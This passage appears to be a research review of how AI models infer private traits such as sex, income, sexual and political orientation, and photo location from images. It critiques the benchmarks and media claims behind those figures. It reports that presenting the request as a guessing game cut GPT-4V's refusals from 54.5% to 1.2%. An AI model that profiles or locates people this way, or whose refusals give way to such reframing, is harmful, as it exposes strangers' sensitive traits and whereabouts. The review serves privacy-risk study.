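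Inferring personal attributes from a photo of a room requires assuming that the room belongs to the person who posted the photo. When a system infers attributes from faces, it is hard to tell whether it has learned anything about faces or only about makeup, glasses and camera angles.

### Rooms, desks and kitchens

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, tested the inference of personal attributes from scenes. Three of the four researchers had worked on the Reddit comment study, and they kept much of its method. They drew photographs from 48 Reddit forums, including r/mealprepsunday, r/bookshelf, r/catpictures and r/battlestations (for gaming desks), by picking a forum at random and then a photograph from it. They wanted pictures of things rather than people, and only 9.7% of their labels come from photographs that show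 any part of a person.

The researchers labelled the photographs themselves, using the image, web search and reverse image search to record whatever they could reliably infer about the poster. They then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted. The remaining 554 labels make up the Visual Inference-Privacy dataset, which they have kept private.

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, matched 77.6% of the labels, the best result among seven models. The best open-weight model, CogAgent-VQA, matched 66.4%.

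| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Place of the photograph | 92 | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Income (five bands) | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Home location | 77 | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
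| Has a partner or not | 26 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |
| All | 554 | 77.6% | 66.4% | 60.8% |

These location scores are generous because the headline figure counts a guess as correct if it names the right country, even when the label is a city. In the scoring instructions' example, a guess of New York City for a photograph from Los Angeles is graded "less precise" and therefore passes. If only guesses that match the label's level of detail count, GPT-4V's score falls from 87.0% to 58.4% on home location and from 79.3% to 34.8% on the place of the photograph. Its overall score falls to about 66%, which is the better figure to compare with the 85% for Reddit comments, because Staab and colleagues also excluded less precise answers from their headline figure.

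The score for sex needs care for a different reason, which is that 108 of the 128 labels come from photographs with no person in them, so the labellers went by things like furniture and decoration. GPT-4V's agreement with them partly reflects shared ideas about what men's and women's rooms look like. Some of these labels are surely true, since the forums include r/malelivingspace and r/femalelivingspace, where the choice of forum confirms the guess. Gemini Pro scored close to chance mostly because it often answered that nobody could infer sex from a picture without a person. The test counted that as an error, though it is a reasonable answer for many rooms.

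Income seems hard to infer from a photograph. GPT-4V and the much weaker CogAgent-VQA both got about half of the cases right, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five income bands. Their similar results suggest that the photographs or the labels limit accuracy.

GPT-4V's accuracy depended heavily on how the request was worded, so a test that used only the plain question would have greatly understated its ability. When simply asked for an attribute, the model refused 54.5% of the time and was right 20.6% of the time. Presenting the task as a guessing game cut refusals to 1.2% and raised accuracy to 76.0%. Adding step-by-step reasoning and hints about where to look raised accuracy only slightly, to 77.6%.

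Tömekçe and colleagues also let GPT-4V zoom in. Models at the time received images at limited resolution, so GPT-4V might detect a document on a fridge but be unable to read it. The researchers asked it to name up to three regions to enlarge, then sent back a crop of each, covering 16% of the picture. In their example, the enlarged document turned out to be a Colorado tax form.

Zooming raised precise accuracy by 6.5 points on home location (five more photographs out of 77) and by 4.3 points on where the photograph was taken (four more out of 92). The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for home location, 59.2% rising to 65.8%, but the gain is about the same. Zooming did not change how often the model got the home country right. It therefore helped when photographs contained small print, which most don't.

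The labelling took about 40 hours and would have cost roughly $1,400, while GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12. The savings in time and money may matter more than the accuracy, because they make it affordable to study a million strangers' kitchens rather than just one.

### Whose room is it?

The instructions told the researchers to label each photograph "assuming the image belongs to the user". The prompt made a similar assumption by asking GPT-4V for the location or income of the person posting the image. This assumption is usually safe for a desk on r/battlestations, but less so for r/houseporn, r/interestingasfuck or r/cityporn, where people often post pictures of places they have only visited or admired. A flag on a dormitory wall might also belong to a roommate.

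The check against comments catches some of these errors, but a label is kept if no comment contradicts it. If someone posts a photograph of their parents' expensive kitchen and never mentions money, the label "high income" stays, and a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Tömekçe and colleagues labelled the place of the photograph separately from the poster's home, so a holiday picture need not lead to a wrong label for the home. But this means that 92 of the 554 labels describe the photograph and not the person.

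The check also makes the test easier. If a man's flat looks to the labellers like a woman's, but his comments show that he is a man, the researchers drop that label, so no model loses a point for the same mistake. An attacker who profiles strangers will come across such flats and get them wrong. The 77.6% accuracy therefore applies only to photographs that were not found to have misled the labellers.

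Researchers have since begun to treat distinguishing an album's owner from the other people in it as a separate task. *PAL-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on reconstructing a person's life from a generated photo album, and it scores 840 facts about the album's owner separately from the names and relationships of 653 other people. An agent gets credit for a relationship only if it assigns it to the right person. For *PhotoBench* (2026), researchers bought complete albums from consenting people and identified the owner before experts labelled the other recurring faces by relationship, such as spouse or colleague. The same problem arises on phones, which often hold pictures of relatives.

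### Newer models, mostly tested on invented people

GPT-4V dates from 2023, and models have improved a lot since. Tömekçe and colleagues found that models ranked in nearly the same order on their photographs as on a general test of visual reasoning, so today's best models would probably do better on the same set. The set is private, so more recent tests use other material.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on 12 attributes of synthetic people, first with text alone and then with images added. With images, Gemini scored 99.82 out of 100 on sex. This isn't comparable with GPT-4V's 94.5%, because these images could show the person directly, and recognising someone's sex from a picture of them is an old ability. Adding images also raised the Qwen model's score on appearance, which pictures show directly, from 1.28 to 33.93. These scores measure how much images add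 to text when they show the answer. They don't measure how often a model is wrong about a real person from their photos.

Two other tests suggest that the risk comes mainly from combining clues. Fifty photographs can show a person's commute, climate and friends, far more than the one weak guess that a picture of a bookshelf may support. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models on 36 attributes in Chinese and English, and concluded that a model's reasoning contributes more to the risk than its ability to recognise what is in a picture. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced HolmesEye, in which a vision-language model describes a person's photographs and a language model looks for patterns across them, and reported that it outperformed human analysts.

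### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

The best-known claim about faces comes from Wang and Kosinski (2018), who tested whether software could tell gay people from straight people by their faces. They collected photographs of white Americans from a dating website and inferred each person's orientation from the gender they were seeking. The critics discussed below report that 35,326 images were used for training and testing. An existing face-recognition network, built to tell celebrities apart, converted each face into a list of numbers, and Wang and Kosinski trained a simple classifier on those numbers.

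The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) is the share of pairs, each with one gay and one straight person, in which it gives the gay person the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. With one photograph per person, the classifier got 81% for men and 71% for women. With five photographs, it got 91% and 83%. Human judges got 61% and 54%.

Accuracy from the outline of the face alone was 75% for men and 63% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape, since people can't easily change the outline of their faces.

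The claim attracted much attention before the paper appeared in print. MIT Technology Review's *Facial recognition is getting incredibly powerful and ever more controversial* (2017) reported that the software was better than people at detecting sexual orientation from pictures. Two large LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the work "junk science". The paper's figures have held up better than that phrase suggests, but its explanation for them has not.

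### Makeup, glasses and the angle of the camera

*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, argues that people choose dating photographs to attract a particular group, and that this explains Wang and Kosinski's result. It notes that in the average faces Wang and Kosinski published, the straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, the gay man wore glasses and the straight man had a darker beard.

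They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their habits, along with questions about gender and orientation. The answers were consistent with the average faces. Straight women wore more makeup. Gay men and women wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in glasses. Among men under 31, those attracted to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. They were also more likely to work outdoors, which could explain the darker skin that Wang and Kosinski had attributed to testosterone.

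Their most telling result used no photographs. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin when both or neither did. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised the accuracy to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's network was 71% accurate for women from a single picture.

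They suggested camera angle as an explanation for differences in face shape, which eyeshadow can't produce. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they proposed that straight men tend to hold the camera low while straight women tend to hold it high.

This shows that presentation could contain enough information to explain the score for women. It doesn't show that the network relied on presentation, because the people who answered the questions were not the people in the photographs. The essay has no equivalent figure for men, on whom the network scored higher. Its evidence on camera angle comes from looking at average faces, not from measuring the angles.

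For a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) collected 20,910 dating photographs of 10,372 people from many countries and rebuilt the two main classifiers. With one photograph per person, the network-based classifier got 68% of pairs right for men and 77% for women. A classifier that used only the positions of facial features got 62% and 72%.

Leuner then reduced each picture to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, which removes the shape of every feature. A classifier trained on those 25 squares scored 63% for men and 72% for women, about the same as the classifier based on facial shape. Differences in lighting, makeup, skin tone, background or camera could produce this result.

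The source of the photographs is another possible explanation. Every straight person in the data came from one general dating site, while about 90% of the photographs of gay men and 93% of those of lesbians came from two other sites that cater only to gay men or only to lesbians. Leuner notes that different sites may compress images differently and that a classifier could detect this. A system that learned to recognise the website would score well in this test but be useless on photographs from anywhere else. The sites may also differ in their mix of countries.

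Leuner's tests gave mixed evidence on whether particular cues explain the result. The score stayed at about 67% when each group had equal numbers of bearded and clean-shaven men, and it barely changed when Leuner balanced glasses. Head angle correlated only weakly with orientation, and the strongest correlation was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads to one side. So no single one of these cues explains the result. But balancing beards doesn't control for makeup, lighting or the website, and several weak cues together can be as useful as one strong cue. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors had photographed themselves in two styles, one more stereotypically gay and one more stereotypically straight. Leuner's classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label, but that test used only six photographs.

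Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* (2022) lists Leuner's thesis as a successful replication. The thesis confirms that a classifier can separate the two groups in dating photographs, but its detailed results differ from those of the original study. Wang and Kosinski's classifier did better on men, while Leuner's did better on women. The outline of the face was one of the best clues in the original study and one of the worst in Leuner's. If hormones had shaped the faces, the same features should have mattered in both studies. The other replication listed is a 2022 paper by D. Wang, whose title attributes the signal to "presentation in self-posted facial images".

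Where such a system would work depends on whether it relies on facial structure or on presentation, such as makeup. A classifier that relies on how people present themselves to possible partners could sort dating profiles but would probably fail on passport photographs.

### Political orientation

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) applied a similar method to 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Most were users of a dating site, and about 108,000 were American Facebook users who had taken a personality quiz. The classifier correctly identified the conservative in 72% of liberal-conservative pairs. People are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks, and predictions from a 100-item personality questionnaire were right 66% of the time for the Facebook users.

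Some of this accuracy comes from demographics, since older people, men and white people in the United States are more often conservative. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell to 69%. He also tested head angle, facial expression, facial hair and glasses, which together reached only 59%, so the classifier was using something else as well. Kosinski acknowledged that better measurements of these features might account for the whole result, but argued that this matters little for privacy, because nobody can disguise their expression and head angle all the time.

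Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, pointed out that nobody had mapped which parts of a photograph such classifiers use to tell left-wing from right-wing people. Kosinski and two colleagues took the next step by photographing people under controlled conditions.

### Faces without makeup, hair or expression

For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory at an American university. Participants wore identical black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and makeup, and shaved off any facial hair. They pulled their hair back, faced the camera squarely and relaxed their faces. The researchers cropped each picture from the hairline to the chin. They measured political orientation with five questions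 about voting and attitudes, then statistically removed the part of the answers that age, gender and ethnicity could predict.

Under these conditions, the correlation between the classifier's predictions and people's answers was 0.22, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Kosinski and colleagues compare this with how well job interviews predict performance. By another of their measures, using the face made the typical error only 2.4% smaller than guessing the average for everyone.

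The classifier's correlation on the official portraits of 3,401 politicians was 0.13. The conversion Kosinski used for the earlier study gives about 57% of pairs classified correctly, compared with 72% for the million online photographs.

The gap between the online and laboratory results could mean that much of the online accuracy came from how people presented themselves in their photos. But the laboratory classifier learned from 591 faces and the earlier one from hundreds of thousands, and more data alone would be expected to improve accuracy. Kosinski and colleagues mention both explanations. Their participants were also mostly liberal and had an average age of 22, which left less variation to detect.

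The paper's claim that people did as well as the classifier is weaker than it sounds. The correlation for one human rater was 0.02, no better than chance. The reported 0.21 comes from averaging 11 raters per face, which was possible for only 145 faces. The correlation fell to 0.16 with 12 raters and 0.02 with 13. The researchers attributed the drop to the shrinking number of faces, but noise from the small sample could also have inflated the 0.21.

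The study by Kosinski and colleagues is still the best evidence that faces carry some signal of political orientation when makeup, hair, clothing and expression are removed. A map of the areas that mattered highlighted the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the region around the mouth, while background and hair contributed almost nothing. The only measurable difference that stood out was that liberals had slightly smaller lower faces, which alone gave a correlation of 0.11. Stable features need not be inborn, and Kosinski and colleagues suggest that diet, sun exposure, alcohol and wealth may alter faces over the years. They also recorded ethnicity only as white or not white. The result held among the white participants, but that group may include differences in ancestry that correlate with politics.

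### From a pair to a crowd

Picking the gay person from a pair of faces is easier than judging a single face, because exactly one person in the pair is gay. Someone looking at a crowd doesn't know how many people in it are gay, and most of the faces will belong to straight people. In 2018, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson raised this objection to Wang and Kosinski's work.

The table shows how the base rate affects a classifier's results in a group of 10,000 men. It assumes that 600 of them are gay, because about 6% of the people in Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' survey identified as gay or lesbian. The AUC alone doesn't determine how many gay men a classifier would correctly flag, so the table also assumes that the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves with the same spread. It compares a lenient rule, which flags anyone whose score is closer to the gay average than to the straight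 one, with a strict rule that wrongly flags only 1% of straight men.

| Photographs per man | Rule | Men flagged | Gay men among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (81% of pairs) | Lenient | 2,953 | 440 | 15% | 73% |
| One (81% of pairs) | Strict | 177 | 83 | 47% | 14% |
| Five (91% of pairs) | Lenient | 2,110 | 497 | 24% | 83% |
| Five (91% of pairs) | Strict | 294 | 200 | 68% | 33% |

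With one photograph and the lenient rule, the classifier is wrong about 85% of the men it flags. In a test with equal numbers of gay and straight men, the same rule would be wrong about 27%. The strict rule is much more precise, but it misses most gay men and still wrongly flags 94 straight ones. These figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that the classifier works as well on a crowd as on the dating photographs it was trained on.

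The system can still cause harm. A man flagged under the strict rule with five photographs is about 11 times as likely as a random man to be gay, and police in a country that prosecutes gay people may not care that a third of the men flagged this way are not gay.

Liberals and conservatives are both common, but many people are neither. On the dating site, 27% of users called themselves conservative and 23% liberal. Kosinski left out the rest, including the 17% who chose centrist and the 26% who did not know. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the classifier's 72% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 66% accuracy when it judges one liberal or conservative at a time. If it had to label every user of the site as liberal or conservative, its label would match the user's own description only about a third of the time.

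Kosinski and colleagues accept that the laboratory result can't establish any one person's politics. They argue that crude estimates are still useful for mass persuasion, where a campaign sends millions of messages and a wrong guess wastes only one.

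## Where a photograph was taken

A guess about where a photograph was taken is usually easier to check than one about politics or sexuality, because a camera or a map service stores the coordinates. Geolocation scores are hard to compare, though, because testers use different photographs and differ in how close a guess must be to count as correct. In recent tests, the best vision-language model placed between 16% and 61% of photographs within 1 km of the true location.

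### From clues to coordinates

In *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and Cheng (2025) studied the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it located street scenes. In one scene, the model first used the words "KHUSUS INAP" and "KELUAR" on signs to narrow the location to Indonesia or Malaysia. It then identified Gambir Station in Jakarta from a railway company's logo, the name "Gambir" and a national monument in the distance. According to Zhang and Cheng, the model finally compares the area with Google Maps and Street View and gives coordinates.

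Zhang and Cheng sorted the clues in Gemini's explanations into 16 types and compared the location errors associated with each. Building style appeared in 97% of cases, but guesses were closest when the clues included a station, bus stop or airport, and next closest when they included readable text. Gemini rarely used vehicles as clues, and its guesses were poor when it did, partly because Google blurs number plates. These are only correlations. A scene with a bus stop usually has many other clues, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

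Altering the pictures is a more direct test. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 500 dashcam pictures from 18 European cities, and it placed 55% of them within 1 km of their true location. When software blurred the text it could find, the score fell only to 50%. Replacing a random tenth of the pixels with blurred ones cut it to 42%. The software may have missed some signs, but Gemini didn't depend on reading them.

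The errors Zhang and Cheng measured were also uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error on 300 street panoramas was 141 km, but its median error was only 1.1 km. (The paper's table labels the medians as standard deviations, but the numbers only make sense as medians.) With a decisive clue, a model guesses almost the exact spot, but with a vague one it can guess the wrong continent. For example, a model that recognises Spanish colonial buildings may guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but it won't guess a point 200 km outside any of them.

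The panoramas made the task easier than an ordinary snapshot would. Each combined views in four directions and was taken within about 10 km of the centre of one of the world's 1,000 most populous cities. A model could therefore get within 25 km by naming the right city and giving the coordinates of its centre. Gemini placed 82% of the panoramas within 25 km. The 49% it placed within 1 km is more impressive, because the city centre would rarely be that close.

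Extra tools and elaborate methods don't always help. Zhang and Cheng cite an earlier study in which access to Street View and Google Lens sometimes made models' guesses worse. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain request with GeoMiner, a method that has a model collect clues before guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city 51% of the time with the plain request and 49% with GeoMiner. An attacker with no special skill can apparently get most of the accuracy these models are capable of.

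### What a hit leaves to search

A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 square kilometres and, in a dense city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, contains about 31,000 people. At the same density, a 500-metre radius contains about 7,900 people and a 100-metre radius about 310. A 25 km radius, the usual limit for counting a guess as correct at "city" level, covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres, which can include a whole metropolitan area. In countryside with 50 people per square kilometre, a 1 km radius contains only about 160 people.

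The searcher also doesn't know which guesses are correct. Gemini's 1 km circles contain the camera 49% of the time, so about half of them are wrong. Someone who already knows the target's name or face can rule out most of the people in a circle and discard a wrong circle fairly quickly, but a stranger with one photograph can't do either.

### What the public claims measured

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) states that vision-language models can now determine where "any given photo" was taken, with striking speed and accuracy. The report grew out of a British research project that also funded a test of 25 models, which gives little support to the word "any". In that test, published as *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues found that the best model on generic street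 views, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 11.6% of them within 100 km of where they were taken. The same model placed 61% of photographs like those people post on social media within 1 km.

McAfee's *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time* (July 2026) describes a test of two free models on 21,236 travel pictures from public research collections. McAfee is a security company that sells a scam detector. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 30B was right 91% of the time and Google's Gemma 3 27B 87%. An answer counted as right if it named the correct city and country, so the figures don't measure street-level accuracy. McAfee's main worry was that scammers could use the city to write a convincing message, for example one that mentions "your recent stay in Lisbon".

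Others repeated the figure without saying that it was for identifying the city. The OECD's *AI-Powered Image Analysis Enables Scammers to Infer Photo Locations and Personalize Attacks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reported that the models "accurately identify locations in 87–91% of travel photos". ConsumerAffairs' *Thanks to AI, your vacation photos may be helping scammers target you* (2026) told readers that a model could determine where a travel photo came from roughly nine times out of ten. A reader could easily take either sentence to mean that the models identify the exact spot.

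Even as a city-level figure, 91% is unusually high. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a Qwen3 VL 30B model placed within 25 km 36% of the images in Im2GPS3k, a standard set of Flickr photographs, and 16% of those in another set, EarthWhere. The most likely explanation is McAfee's choice of pictures. McAfee says landmarks, skylines and popular destinations were easiest to identify, and that beaches, rural roads and hotel rooms lowered accuracy.

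McAfee also tested 102 photographs that its staff had never posted, and had staff put their own pictures into ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. It reports that accuracy dropped in the chatbot trial, "but not by much", without giving a figure. Its examples include a Maya temple, which should be easy to place, and a much harder sunset that ChatGPT correctly placed in Hastings-on-Hudson, near New York. McAfee chose three successes for its article, so they show that such results are possible but not how often they occur.

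Academic papers sometimes make stronger claims than McAfee. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that these models expose home addresses and daily routines through casually shared photographs. None of the scores in this section measures how often a model finds someone's home.

### The same model on different photographs

Grainge and colleagues' 61% comes from GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 photographs chosen to resemble social media posts. About 85% of them contain text, such as a shop sign, and half come from the United States. Every model's score is a whole percentage, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had scored all 1,000 photographs, so they probably scored only 100. With a sample that small, chance could move the score by about ten points either way.

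Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, built the KoreaGEO dataset from 1,080 South Korean street views, divided evenly among nine kinds of place, including markets and housing estates. The table shows their best result without captions alongside results from the tests above.

| Photographs | Test by | Model | Within 1 km | At a wider limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like social media posts, mostly with text | Grainge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 61% | – |
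| Dashcam pictures, 18 European cities | Jin and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 74% within 10 km |
| Panoramas from very large cities | Zhang and Cheng | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 82% within 25 km |
| Mixed sets, famous landmarks removed | Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 55% within 25 km |
| South Korean street views | Wang, Shao and Kim | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 42% within 20 km |
| Generic street views, worldwide | Grainge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | – | 12% within 100 km |

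Gemini 2.5 Pro appears three times, with scores of 49%, 16% and 16%. The model was the same or nearly the same each time, but the photographs and prompts differed. Switching to a newer model made less difference. On Wu and colleagues' photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city 51% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Captions can matter more than either. Wang, Shao and Kim had o3, an OpenAI model, write two Korean captions for each picture, one vague and one that named the place or its surroundings. The vague captions hardly changed Gemini's score at 1 km, and six of the ten models did slightly worse with them. With the specific captions, Gemini placed 56% of the pictures within 1 km, up from 16%, and 98% within 20 km, up from 42%. Llama 3.2 90B, a much weaker model, gained about as much at 20 km, from 28% to 83%. A caption that specific largely gives the location away,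 and the model mostly looks it up.

The Korean results also need a baseline. Wang, Shao and Kim told the models that every picture came from South Korea, and a quarter of the pictures came from Seoul, so a program that always answered "central Seoul" would have placed at least about 25% of them within 20 km. Llama's 28% and Qwen2 VL 72B's 29% are barely better than that, while Gemini's 42% shows real skill.

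The models were biased towards Seoul and often placed pictures from middle-sized cities there. They located 37% of urban scenes to within 20 km, but only 14% of rural ones. Wang, Shao and Kim measured the bias using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its guesses over more cities. Gemini's guesses were as varied as an even choice among about 33 cities, and Qwen2's were as varied as an even choice among about four. Someone who lives in a small town is therefore harder to locate, and a model is more likely to place them in the capital by mistake.

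### Against amateurs and champions

*Doxing via the Lens* (2025), an often-cited study of o3, focused on private-looking pictures. According to Zhang and Cheng, an early version used 50 personal selfies from the internet, on which o3 did far better than non-experts. The study's researchers then built a set of 500 photographs, mostly from California. They staged more than 100 scenes for it, including selfies with partly hidden faces and revealing backgrounds. They asked simply "Where is it?" and treated a concrete address in the reply as a possible leak.

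Wang, Li and colleagues report that o3's average error was 21 times smaller than that of non-experts. An average distance depends mostly on the worst guesses. Suppose a person and a model both find the right street in nine cases out of ten. If the person misses by 2,100 km in the tenth case and the model by 100 km, the model's average error is about 21 times smaller, although they are equally good at finding streets. The study is good evidence that o3 has more geographical knowledge than an untrained person, but the ratio is little help in estimating how often o3 could find an exact address.

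Untrained people with ordinary tools may do better than people working alone. *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 60 people tried to work out where pictures were taken, using either a traditional search engine or one based on a language model. The group with the traditional engine was more accurate, and over half of the other group had trouble phrasing their questions. Both groups used older tools, and current models need much less help with phrasing.

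Top human players still do better than the best models, at least on the game GeoGuessr. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, which explored Street View scenes by turning, zooming and moving, without internet access. On 42 rounds from two world finals, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770. The comparison is rough because the players had a minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and had to state coordinates without a map. Using the better of two human guesses also favours the players.

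Mao and colleagues use the game's formula, in which points fall exponentially with distance, to convert those averages into distances of 207 km for Claude and 70 km for the players. These are not typical errors, since a model that was exactly right in 87% of rounds and gave no answer in the rest would also come out at about 207 km.

Missing answers greatly affect the results of this test. Across all models, 46% of attempts at championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps without answering or declined to guess. Grok 4.3's average error on Mao and colleagues' own locations was 1,750 km, but about 184 km on the ones it answered. Those may have been the easier ones, but an attacker could ask again or switch models when a model didn't answer.

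Unusable answers affect scores on other benchmarks too. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable answer in 61% of Grainge and colleagues' cases, often because it refused. In the same test, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 got identical scores on every measure, including 2% for cities. Grainge and colleagues say these models consistently failed to give direct predictions, so the 2% probably reflects a problem with the format of their answers. The larger Gemma scored 87% in McAfee's test.

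### Landmarks

A photograph of the Eiffel Tower is easy to place, and its owner probably doesn't mind others knowing where it was taken. Wu and colleagues therefore separated pictures like this from the rest of a sample of 1,779 photographs drawn from four test sets. Software picked out the main objects in each picture, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether any was a world-famous landmark that the photographer had meant to show. About 40% of all the photographs, and 53% of those from Im2GPS3k, fell into this group.

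| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Landmark pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right country | 94% | 88% |
| Right city | 73% | 48% |
| Within 25 km | 82% | 55% |
| Within 1 km | 31% | 16% |

In Wu's test, city accuracy would be about 58% on all the pictures together, and it falls to 48% without the landmark pictures. Accuracy at 1 km falls from about 22% to 16%. Wu and colleagues write that city accuracy drops from 73% to 48%, but 73% is the score on landmark pictures alone.

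Even that may overstate the effect, because Gemini, the model that Wu and colleagues tested in this comparison, also helped to decide which pictures counted as landmarks. A landmark that Gemini didn't recognise would tend to stay among the "other" pictures and lower that group's score. The sorting had other errors too. Two people checked the landmark pictures from one of the four sets and confirmed 87% of the labels.

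Landmarks matter much less for naming a country. McAfee said the models almost always got the country right when they missed the city, which fits the 88% here, at least for well-photographed parts of the world.

### Pictures that were in the system already

Many specialised geolocation systems search a large store of photographs with known coordinates for pictures similar to the new one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that this approach inflates test scores. In four of the five standard benchmarks they checked, between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from people who also had pictures in the reference data. One person's photographs tend to share a camera, habits and a region, so a system can find the place by recognising the photographer.

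Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on 4,536 Flickr photographs by removing pictures from the store. With the full store, GeoRanker, the leading system, placed 33% of the test photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. The store contained copies of 467 of these photographs. GeoRanker's score fell to 25% when the researchers removed the copies and a random selection of other pictures. It fell to 12% when they instead removed every picture by the photographers in the test set, which left a store of the same reduced size.

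The same thing happened with OpenStreetView-5M, the street-view collection that Grainge and colleagues sampled. Its designers kept test pictures at least 1 km from training pictures, but 98% of the test pictures came from contributors who also had pictures in the training set. Separating the contributors cut the country accuracy of three specialised systems by 27 to 39 points, while removing the same number of pictures at random changed it by about one point. However, *Pinpoint* (2026) presents its score on this collection as a check that its system works on unseen data.

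General models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol don't use the store, so their scores stayed the same and they rose to first and second place. Gemini placed 24% of the Flickr photographs within 1 km and named the right country for 66% of a sample of the street views, which is some of the best recent evidence that models can't place every photograph. The unchanged scores don't show that the general models had never seen the pictures, because Jiang and colleagues could not remove anything from those models' training data, which might include public Flickr photographs.

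Im2GPS3k has no such overlap between photographers, but only 198 people took its 2,997 pictures, and ten of them took a third of the set. *SpotAgent* (2026), a specialised system that doesn't use a picture store, placed 14% of these pictures within 1 km of where they were taken and 40% within 25 km.

New photographs are a cleaner test for memorised pictures. Wang, Shao and Kim took 270 pictures in Seoul and compared them with 270 Street View pictures of the city. Four of seven models placed fewer of the new pictures within 1 km of the true location, and three placed more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 77 pictures to 64, which could easily be chance or a difference between the places. Six of the seven placed more of the new pictures within 100 metres, probably because these were sharper and had clearer text. The new pictures should have been much harder if the models' skill had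 come mainly from memorised Street View images.

Most models also did better on the new pictures at 20 km, but that result deserves little weight because nearly every guess of "Seoul" counts as correct at that distance. Some small models outscored larger ones because they guessed Seoul more often.

Mao and colleagues checked for memorisation differently. Broadcasts of the GeoGuessr finals could have entered the models' training data, so the researchers chose another 80 Street View locations themselves, leaving out any with a famous landmark in the opening view. The models worked offline, so they could not look up the answers. If they had memorised the finals, they should have scored higher on those locations, but 19 of the 23 scored higher on the new ones. This is good evidence that they had not memorised the finals, though both sets come from Street View, which may be well represented in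 their training data.

### Coordinates in the file and assistants that know their user

Phones often write coordinates into a photograph's file. If an assistant can read this data, giving it the original file doesn't test whether it can work out the location from the image. Wang, Shao and Kim took the correct locations for their Seoul pictures from this data, then deleted it before testing the models. Grainge and colleagues also removed it, as did *Not Where You Think* (2026), whose test set also leaves out famous landmarks. McAfee's main test didn't use the data either.

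None of these tests scored the same photographs with the coordinates left in, so nobody knows how much coordinates inflate accuracy in casual demonstrations. The models' skill doesn't depend on them, though, since GPT-4.1's 61% and Gemini's 49% both come from the picture alone.

An assistant may also have information about its user's rough location from the internet connection, saved memories or earlier chats. People often test these tools on pictures taken near home, so guesses that lean towards the user's town will seem impressively accurate.

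Most of the benchmarks in this section avoid this problem because researchers sent the pictures to the models through programming interfaces, without a user's history. McAfee ran its two main models on its own computers, but for its staff trial with consumer chatbots, it doesn't say whether employees used their personal accounts or had memory switched on. If they did, ChatGPT's answer for the Hastings-on-Hudson sunset would be less remarkable, since it might have guessed a New York suburb from information other than the photo. The Korean study's prompt gave a weaker hint by naming the country, which ruled out the largest errors.

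### Commercial tools

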